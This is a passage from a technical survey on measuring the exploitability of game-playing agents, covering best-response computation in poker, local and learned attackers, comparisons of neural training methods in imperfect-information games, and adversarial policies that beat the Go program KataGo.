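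Kubicek and colleagues also calculated exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a five-card version of Goofspiel, and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board, using blueprints from the beginning, middle and end of training. All the methods they tested, including the one-update search, made the weaker blueprints less exploitable, and resolving usually helped most. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, however, resolving slightly increased exploitability, even when it had more time. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that errors from unfinished training built up over successive decisions, and that the samples and estimated payoffs added noise.

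In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues could test the improved agents only by playing them against blueprints from other training runs. Both approaches did better than the one-update search, and extra training during play won more than 80% of games in Battleship. These experiments used their own implementation of the one-update search, not Ataraxos itself. The unsafe approach often beat resolving despite its weaker guarantee, but they caution that such match results are an imperfect guide to exploitability.

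## How exploitability is measured, and what it showed in poker

For years, developers of hold'em programs could compare them only by having them play each other. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) then introduced a practical way to compute an exact best response in limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em is still far too large for this, so researchers build an opponent by search or training and measure how much it wins against the program.

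### Computing an exact best response

The ordinary calculation works backwards through the game and visits every situation once. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ situations, so the calculation would take about ten years at three billion situations per second.

Johanson and colleagues saved most of this time by walking through the public tree, which branches only on what both players can see. The Kuhn poker "maniac" described earlier shows how this works. As first player, the maniac bets with every jack and king but never with a queen, so the betting probabilities for the three cards are 1, 0 and 1. This one list determines the best reply to a bet for every card the second player may hold:

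- With a jack, the second player must be facing a king and folds.
- With a queen, the second player faces a jack or a king equally often. Calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, so the player calls.
- With a king, the second player must be facing a jack and calls.

The ordinary method would look up the maniac's policy again for each card. In hold'em, a player can have up to 1,326 hands at each point in the public tree, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that reusing the list made the calculation about 110 times faster.

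They also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of the game. Once all five public cards are known, each player can have 1,081 hands, which makes more than a million pairs. The program sorts the hands by strength and moves up the list, keeping a running total of the probability of the weaker opposing hands. It then corrects for opposing hands that share a card with the player's own. This was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair. They made the public tree 21.5 times smaller by treating situations that differ only by a swap of suits as one.

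The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts that take about 4.5 minutes each. One processor would need 76 days, but 72 processors would finish in just over a day.

### Exploitability and match results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and listed it alongside each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant.

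| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as the two Hyperborean programs, yet it came out level with them or slightly ahead. PULPO was more exploitable than GS6.IRO but lost less to Rockhopper. PULPO's developers designed it never to randomise so that it would win more from weak opponents, and it won the part of the competition that ranked programs by total winnings.

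Even the best of these programs would lose 135 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, while professionals consider 50 mbb/g a good win rate. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could win that much without knowing the program's complete policy in advance. A program that always calls would lose 1,163 mbb/g to a perfect opponent.

All the programs that aimed at an equilibrium solved an abstraction of the game, and the new calculation showed how well this worked in the real game. Earlier researchers had found toy games in which a finer abstraction produced a more exploitable policy. In limit hold'em, however, larger abstractions consistently produced less exploitable policies with all four techniques that Johanson and colleagues tested.

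In two abstractions, the policy's exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly as CFR continued, even though the policy kept getting closer to equilibrium within the abstraction. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

Johanson and colleagues also found that solving a game with slightly wrong payoffs could produce a less exploitable policy. The developers of Polaris, which played against professionals in 2008, had made some of its policies more aggressive by computing them as if the winner of a hand received 7% extra. One of these policies had an exploitability of 227 mbb/g in the real game, compared with 235 for a policy computed with the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may have masked some of the errors caused by the abstraction.

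### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), a simple opponent for testing no-limit programs. LBR can see the probabilities in the program's policy but not its cards. It plays a hand as follows:

1. At the start, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards that the program could hold.
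2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. When it is LBR's turn, it works out its chance of winning if neither player bets again, averaged over the public cards still to come. This gives the value of checking or calling.
4. For each bet it considers, it works out how often the program would fold and its own chance of beating the hands that would stay in.
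5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than folding.

If there is no bet to match, the value of betting b chips into a pot of P is

f × P + (1 − f) × [ w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b ]

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is LBR's chance of beating the hands that remain. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and LBR wins 40% of the time if there are no more bets. Checking is then worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes half the program's hands fold and LBR beats 20% of the rest, the bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (40 − 80) = 30 chips, so LBR checks. If the program folds 70% of the time instead, the bet is worth 58 chips and LBR bluffs.

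LBR's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because LBR plays by the rules and uses only information available to a best response, which therefore wins at least as much. The bound can be well below the true value because LBR looks only one action ahead and ignores all later betting.

Lisý and Bowling showed this with a program that always calls. The best response waits for all the public cards and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. With 200 big blinds per player, this wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead, even if later cards might put it behind. When they forced it to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

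### What LBR won from no-limit programs

The next table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g against four competition programs and Full Cards, a program Lisý and Bowling used to separate two sources of error. "Few" means LBR could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in, while "many" means it could fold, call or make one of 56 bets, including all in. In rounds where LBR was not in use, the LBR player always checked or called.

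| LBR's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fold or call | all | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| few | last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| many | all | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| many | last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In its best setting, LBR won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of the competition programs, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in every match between the top three was less than 24 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, before their deadline.

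LBR sometimes did worse when it had more options. It won 5,062 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 when it could choose from many bet sizes in the last two rounds, but only 619 when it could do so in every round. Its early bets made Hyperborean fold before it had put much money in the pot. A true best response could never do worse with more options, so researchers run LBR in several settings and report the highest result.

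Programs that merge hands and drop bets can lose because of either simplification. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to merged hands. When they limited LBR to the bets in the Hyperborean programs' abstractions, so that the programs never had to translate an unexpected bet, LBR still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Allowing other bet sizes added about 300 mbb/g to LBR's winnings against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 version.

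Schmid instead attributes the programs' high exploitability to translation. The Hyperborean results do not support this as the main cause, but the Full Cards results show that translation alone can also cause large losses. Full Cards distinguishes every hand, so LBR could beat it only by using bets outside its abstraction. With four such bet sizes, along with folding, calling and going all in, LBR won 1,849 mbb/g. When LBR could use many bet sizes, choosing at random between nearby sizes during translation reduced the loss from 2,403 to 1,981 mbb/g.

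### DeepStack under the same test

DeepStack does not merge its own hands during play or translate bets, so it should avoid both problems. Moravčík and colleagues tested it against LBR in four settings, and LBR lost in all of them:

| LBR's options | LBR's result against DeepStack (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| fold or call in every round | −428 |
| few bets in the last two rounds | −383 |
| many bets in the last two rounds | −775 |
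| many bets in the second round only | −602 |

They added the last setting because DeepStack relies most on its neural networks in the second round. They also changed the bets that DeepStack considers for its next action, but LBR still lost by about 400 to 480 mbb/g.

These losses do not put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. An opponent playing an equilibrium policy would at least break even on average, so an LBR that loses 383 mbb/g is far from a best response. LBR also lost 536 mbb/g to Full Cards when it could use only that policy's own bets, although an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90 mbb/g.

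The comparison with the competition programs still shows that DeepStack lacks the large, simple weaknesses they shared, since LBR beat Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1 by at least 407 mbb/g in every one of these settings. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that DeepStack is either much less exploitable or has weaknesses that would take a more sophisticated search to find.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

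LBR relies on a rule of thumb for poker. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced that rule with a neural network that learns to beat one fixed agent.

For each decision, their program samples hidden states, such as the agent's cards, with exactly the probabilities that the agent's policy implies. It searches ahead from these samples, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It then trains the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the result of the game.

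They checked the method on policies whose exploitability was known. Their figures are sums over both seats, so the table shows half of each. A2C is a policy gradient method. "Share found" is the fraction of the exact exploitability that each attacker won.

| Game | Policy under attack | Exact exploitability | Share found by learning | Share found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | random | 2.37 chips | 86% | |
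| Leduc hold'em | A2C | 2.39 chips | 93% | |
| Liar's Dice | random | 0.78 points | 94% | |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 0.79 points | 97% | |
| Limit hold'em | always folds | 0.75 big blinds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Limit hold'em | always calls | 1.17 big blinds | 69% | 99% |
| Limit hold'em | random | 4.40 big blinds | 99% | 65% |

The learned attacker did much better than LBR against random play, which takes planning over several actions to exploit fully. LBR did better against the program that always calls, because its assumption about later play was exactly right. These policies are all very weak, so the results do not show how much of a strong agent's exploitability the method would find. Training is also slow. In Leduc, learning a response took 150 seconds, while calculating one exactly took 30 microseconds.

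The same experiments gave another example of misleading match results. In Leduc, a policy very close to equilibrium won 0.72 chips a game from the A2C agent, only 30% of what a best response would have won.

Timbers and colleagues then attacked an AlphaZero-style Go agent they had trained themselves. Without any search, the agent won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The attacker learned to beat the agent however much search it used, but took longer to do so when the agent searched more.

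The attack depended on how computers score finished games. Human players would have removed the stones that could not avoid capture, and the agent would have won. Most computer versions of Go leave these stones on the board and count them. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full and then passed. The agent evaluated its position as a certain win, so it also passed, which ended the game in a loss. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen such boards only early in its training and had forgotten that passing there loses. This was a real error under the rules the agent had trained on, but it would not matter in a game between people. The same question about scoring applies to later attacks on KataGo, a much stronger Go program.

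In chess, the attacker beat an early version of their agent but not versions with at least twice as much training. The later versions were still far from perfect, since even the fully trained network, without search, could not beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game by chance, so it had no successes to learn from.

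### Later attackers in poker

The method of Timbers and colleagues needs the exact probability of every hidden state, which is feasible in hold'em but not in games such as Stratego. Other attackers learn only from playing. In *DREAM* (2020), Steinberger, Lerer and Brown trained an attacker of this kind against their frozen agent in flop hold'em, using deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They then measured the attacker's winnings over a million new hands, to within 5 mbb/g with 95% confidence.

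*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a set of tools for testing no-limit programs, proposes the same approach alongside LBR. A learned attacker can plan several bets ahead and does not need access to the program's probabilities, but it can miss a weakness it never comes across during training.

An attacker can also adapt during a match instead of training against one opponent in advance. AlphaExploitem, a poker agent from Murgoci and colleagues, uses a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models) to process several earlier hands. It trained through self-play against a pool of its own best earlier versions. Its winnings are also only a lower bound on an opponent's exploitability, because it must learn the opponent's habits while playing.

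### How to read an exploitability figure

What a figure means depends on how researchers obtained it:

| Source of the figure | What it tells us about exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|
| exact best response in the whole game | exact value |
| exact best response limited to an abstraction | lower bound |
| winnings of a searched or trained opponent in new games | lower bound, apart from sampling error |
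| a convergence theorem | upper bound, if its assumptions hold |
| exact best response to an average of sampled policies | upper bound on average |
| highest point on an attacker's training curve | neither |

Abstraction-based programs could look almost perfect by the measure in the second row. The early limit hold'em policies of Zinkevich and colleagues lost only 2 or 3 mbb/g to opponents restricted to the same groups of hands. When Johanson and colleagues tested later programs of the same type without restricting the opponents, they found exploitabilities in the hundreds of mbb/g.

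Programs such as ReBeL randomise their search, so researchers estimate their policies by averaging samples. Brown and colleagues averaged ReBeL's policies from 1,024 runs through Liar's Dice and computed a best response to the average. Sampling errors raise the measured exploitability on average, which is why they call their figure an upper bound. For example, if someone estimated a perfectly random rock-paper-scissors player's strategy from 1,024 moves, the frequencies would typically be off by one or two percentage points, and a best response to them would appear to win slightly, although the player is unexploitable.

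The last row applies to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), in which Ding, Su and colleagues trained attackers against agents for two-player video games and reported the highest point on each attacker's smoothed training curve. Picking the highest of many noisy averages overstates the attacker's winnings, but the attacker may also fall short of a best response, which would make the figure understate exploitability.

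In Boxing, Ding and colleagues' best agent had a reported exploitability of −75 points. True exploitability cannot be negative, because Boxing is symmetric and the attacker could have averaged 0 by copying the agent's policy. The result shows only that the attacker did badly, although Ding and colleagues take such results as evidence that the agent cannot be exploited. Attackers with the same training won 69 points from an agent that was trained by ordinary self-play and often hid in a corner. With five times as much training, attackers found weaknesses in the best agent for Double Dunk, a basketball game in which it had also seemed unexploitable.

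Lower bounds also cannot show which of two agents is more exploitable. LBR's highest win rates were 4,020 mbb/g against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, but a better attacker might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

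## Exact exploitability of neural policies in mid-sized games

Researchers need exact exploitability to rank agents reliably. They can compute it in Leduc hold'em, but that game has only 936 information sets, and each comes up many times while a network is being trained. Rudolph and colleagues argue that large games are a different task because an agent must play well in a vast number of situations it has never encountered. They therefore wrote fast best-response programs for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets and used them to compare seven ways of training neural networks.

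### Phantom tic-tac-toe and its relatives

Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. A player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is taken and picks another. In the "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn instead. An information set records every cell the player has tried, in order, and which attempts failed. Moving first is a large advantage because an opponent who cannot see two marks in a row can block them only by guessing. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the first player averages 0.67 points at equilibrium.

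Dark hex hides the moves in the same way. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a 3 × 3 board of hexagonal cells. In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, each player has two five-sided dice.

| Game | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
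| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In dark hex, the first player can win every game by trying cells in a fixed order. The second player therefore loses under optimal play, so only the first player's policy can be exploitable. This strategy fails in the abrupt version, where a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

The new programs use the sequence form, which is about a thousand times more compact than the trees of these games. They find a best response in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

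### Fictitious play and double oracle

Two of the seven methods descend from older algorithms that compute one best response after another. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly adds a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest policies cycle much as they do under regret matching. The average policies approach an equilibrium, but often slowly. The next table gives exploitability after 512 iterations, with each method storing its policy in a table:

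| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, gives each player two networks. One learns a best response through deep Q-learning, and the other imitates the player's past best responses, so it approximates their average. By default, the player uses the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise, so each player mostly trains against the other's average policy.

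Double oracle keeps a list of policies for each player. In each iteration, it solves the small game in which players may only choose from their lists, then adds to each player's list a best response to the opponent's strategy in that solution. In rock-paper-scissors, lists that start with only rock gain paper and then scissors. No new best response exists after that, so the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case, the lists must grow to include every complete plan of play.

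Stopping early is risky because the small game ignores every policy that is not yet on a list. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The second action beats the first by 1 point, and the third beats the second by 2 and draws with the first. If both lists start with only the first action, exploitability is 1. After one iteration the lists also contain the second action. The small game's solution then plays only that action, and exploitability rises to 2. The paper's version of PSRO instead picks the mixture from the list that loses least against its strongest opponent in the full game. In this example, it plays the first action two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, which lowers exploitability to 2/3.

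Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies double oracle to large games. It uses reinforcement learning to approximate each best response, and estimates the small game's payoffs by playing the listed policies against each other. Each iteration therefore requires training a new agent from experience. McAleer and colleagues note that PSRO-based methods had achieved leading results in StarCraft and Stratego.

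### Seven methods and 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had dismissed ordinary policy gradient methods too early. Magnetic mirror descent had done well in earlier tests, and PPO has much the same ingredients. They proposed that such methods, if well tuned, would match or beat neural methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. The comparison covered:

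- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that adds a separate training phase,
- NFSP for fictitious play, PSRO for double oracle and ESCHER for CFR,
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings of each method in each game, with most values between an eighth and eight times their defaults. They ran each setting three times, for 10 million moves per run. They then ran the best five settings for each method and game ten more times each from new random starts. The best of 50 results is partly luck, and the new runs remove that advantage. The two rounds came to 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor hours.

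The three ordinary policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game and PSRO in most, although some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium in dark hex. A method that searches for best responses can find dark hex's fixed winning list by chance, but the abrupt version has no such list.

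Rudolph and colleagues show the final exploitabilities of most methods only in plots, but they list numbers for PSRO's settings. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game from both seats. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the best tenth of settings reached 0.79 or lower, and the median was 0.99. Giving each best response up to 20 times more training made the results worse, with a median of 1, probably because fewer best responses then fitted into 10 million steps.

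Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. The table shows the points per game that PPO won from three of its rivals when they alternated seats:

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

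The weight of the entropy bonus made a large difference to how exploitable the policy gradient methods were. On average, exploitability was lowest with weights between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits problems without an opponent. Earlier researchers who used PPO as a baseline may therefore have set the weight far too low.

### What a best response still wins

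Even the better networks remain exploitable. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of magnetic mirror descent against the original, their version had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex after 10 million steps. An advantage of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe means 14 more wins than losses in every 100 games, and an advantage of 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, which has no draws, means 60 wins in every 100. These figures are probably lower bounds, though the best settings in the main experiment may have produced less exploitable networks than this check did.

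Matches between good agents would not have revealed this weakness. In phantom tic-tac-toe, no two of the three policy gradient methods differed by more than 0.03 points per game.

Discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe, about 350 times lower than the network's 0.14. It had a much easier task, since it went through the whole game 512 times and stored a separate policy for every information set. The networks were trained on only 10 million moves, which in abrupt dark hex is too few to visit each information set even once, so they had to generalise. Policies that generalise in this way can remain far more exploitable than ones computed separately for every information set.

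### How far the comparison goes

Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are variations on two board games, and the ranking of methods was not the same in all five. They tested one method from each competing family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Different kinds of settings, or values much further from the defaults, might also have improved the competing methods' results.

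Training lasted only 10 million moves, or roughly a million games, compared with 5.5 billion games for DeepNash. In preliminary tests, all seven methods were still improving at that point, so the experiment measures how quickly they learn, not which would end up least exploitable.

The short budget may have hurt R-NaD in particular, because its convergence theorem relies on replacing the magnet many times. By default, the program used 256 samples per update and replaced the magnet every 50,000 updates. If it used each sample once, 10 million steps allowed only about 39,000 updates, so the magnet never moved at the default settings. Some of the 50 settings had smaller batches or shorter intervals, but few could have allowed many replacements. The results are therefore weak evidence against moving magnets, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments with NashPG, a moving magnet usually did better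 than a fixed one.

The researchers tuned methods that they expected to lose, and they invite readers to scrutinise this. They took most defaults from public code, but raised the default entropy weight for the policy gradient methods to 0.05 because a larger bonus had worked better. However, they had ties to methods on both sides of the comparison, since Sokota had developed magnetic mirror descent and Farina had helped invent ESCHER. The researchers published every run and the software for computing exploitability, so supporters of other methods can test their own settings.

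### Averaged parameters as a magnet

An entropy bonus pulls a policy equally towards all actions, including terrible ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replaced this uniform magnet with a moving average of the network's own parameters. After each pass through the training data, the magnet's parameters become

(1 − τ) × magnet's parameters + τ × current parameters

If τ is 0.01, the magnet takes 69 updates to absorb half of a lasting change in the network. Once the policy stops using a bad action, that action's probability in the magnet gradually falls. The penalty has a constant weight and is the KL divergence from the magnet to the policy, the reverse of the direction used in magnetic mirror descent. This direction penalises a policy heavily for abandoning actions that are still likely under the magnet.

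Maidment and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, four-card Goofspiel and a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal payoffs. They also made two harder versions of each:

- In the forfeit version, players can give up at any decision, which costs them 1 point more than the worst normal result.
- In the grid version, a player carries out each decision by walking to a particular square, and forfeits by failing to arrive in time.

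In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, the squares for rock, paper and scissors are each four steps away, and the player has exactly four steps. At most 6 of the 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of moves lead to any one of these squares, so a player who moves at random forfeits at least 97% of the time. Because the players do not see each other walk, Maidment and colleagues could convert a walking policy into probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and forfeiting, and compute its exploitability exactly.

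The table shows exploitability averaged over 24 runs. The uniform magnet's penalty decreased either linearly or by a power law like the one used for Ataraxos.

| Game | Uniform magnet, linear | Uniform magnet, power law | EMAgnet: newest policy | EMAgnet: magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| with forfeits | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
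| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| with forfeits | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| with forfeits | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

EMAgnet had no clear advantage in plain rock-paper-scissors, but gained one when a single bad action was added. On the grid, a strong uniform penalty pulled the policy towards forfeiting. By the time the policy could reach the squares, the penalty had become too weak to keep it mixed, and play settled close to a single action.

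In four of the nine games, the magnet was significantly less exploitable than the newest policy. This supports Straka and colleagues' suspicion that an averaged network is more robust, although they could test it in Generals.io only through matches. However, the strategic part of these games is very small, and Maidment and colleagues did not test EMAgnet on the five larger games. EMAgnet's exploitability in Kuhn poker is also far higher than what CFR can reach with a small table.

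### Starting games from recorded positions

A better magnet helps only if the agent sometimes reaches the situations it needs to learn about. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) made the walks longer, with squares 10 or 20 steps away and only just enough time to reach them. An agent moving at random reaches a given square 10 steps away at most once in about 39,000 attempts, and one 20 steps away at most once in about 500 million.

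Some or all of the training games started from positions in 1,000 recorded games, in which a scripted player walked perfectly but chose its cards or bets at random. In Goofspiel with walks of 10 steps, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 points. With walks of 20 steps, it stayed at about 6, and the agent learned nothing useful. Training from recorded positions continued to reduce exploitability at both walk lengths.

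The method can also teach an agent false beliefs. Suppose one player secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors before the other replies. If every training game starts after the first choice, and the recordings contain all three choices equally often, every reply has an average payoff of 0. The second player may then settle on always playing rock, which a real opponent can beat every time with paper. Unsafe subgame solving in poker fails in the same way because it treats the opponent's earlier play as fixed.

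Lanier and colleagues built a game to demonstrate the problem. When all training games began from recorded positions, exploitability settled above 0.7, even in the version without walking. They largely removed the error by starting half the games from the beginning and giving the network an input that indicated how each game had started. In testing, they set this input to "from the beginning". The network could reuse walking skills from the recorded positions while learning its beliefs about the opponent from full games. They found little sign of the problem in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, even when no training games started from the beginning.

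### Learning a model of the game

Running millions of training games is practical in tic-tac-toe but not on a slow, realistic simulator of, say, a computer network under attack. Holeček and Lisý designed NashDreamer for these slow simulators. It learns a model of the game from real play and uses the model to generate extra training games. They accept that well-tuned policy gradient methods reach excellent policies when simulated games are plentiful, and aim only to reduce the number of real games these methods need.

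The model is trained on both players' actions and observations. A model trained on only one player's data could not separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. Holeček and Lisý showed this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever someone plays paper. The model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the one-sided model's predictions became worse than before training. With both actions visible, a simple table could learn all the rules from nine examples, one for each pair of moves.

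A separate network summarises each player's observations, and the policy acts on that summary alone, without access to the opponent's private information. For every real game of five-card Goofspiel, the program generates five imagined games, each played from the beginning. Any policy gradient method can train on both the real and imagined games. Holeček and Lisý mainly used R-NaD, partly because it reportedly needs less tuning for each game, and also tested magnetic mirror descent.

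Across five benchmark games, NashDreamer learned substantially more than model-free methods from the same number of real games, but mainly early in training. It inherits R-NaD's convergence guarantee only if the learned model is perfect. Chance events make a perfect model harder to learn, because part of the training objective rewards the model for keeping its internal state predictable. A newly dealt card is unpredictable, so the model may stop representing it. Holeček and Lisý demonstrated this failure in Leduc hold'em and left it as an open problem.

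## How trained adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers have tested trained adversaries most thoroughly in Go. The game has no hidden information, but exploitability still measures how much a best response would win. Timbers and colleagues had already beaten their own AlphaZero-style Go agent when Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a setting far above human strength, although the adversary itself loses to amateurs.

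Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws.

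KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human.

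### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary has to win by playing legal moves. Its trainers can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. KataGo's network does not change, so it cannot learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. It changes KataGo's own training procedure in three ways:

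- The adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of itself, and learns only from the positions where it was the adversary's turn.
- When the adversary looks ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Ordinary self-play programs assume that the opponent would choose as they do.
- The victim gets stronger in stages. The adversary starts with a random network and would lose every game to the full program, so it first faces early versions of KataGo. It moves on once it wins often enough, and later stages give the victim more search.

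The adversary's predictions are imperfect because they normally leave out the victim's search. Simulating that search would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits.

### The passing attack

Like the attack by Timbers and colleagues, the first adversary exploited computer scoring, which leaves most doomed stones on the board. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo controlled. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so KataGo needed to capture the scattered stones, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and only its corner counted as territory.

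This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo's passing was a real error rather than human-style play. Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for playing that way, and it had trained on these computer rules more than on any others. The error was easy to prevent. The attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits, and with a hand-written rule against passing too early, KataGo won every game against the adversary.

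The rule also had a flaw, because in some positions whoever moves first in a contested area loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the modified program, but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It found a weakness that does not depend on how points are counted. A typical game runs as follows:

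1. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo takes most of the rest of the board.
4. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape. The adversary then captures all of it, which decides the game.

In one analysed game, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started to encircle KataGo's ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. An expert on the research team judged that a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. In games like this, KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

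More search helps KataGo, but not enough. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays both colours equally often, a win rate of 97.3% means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1.

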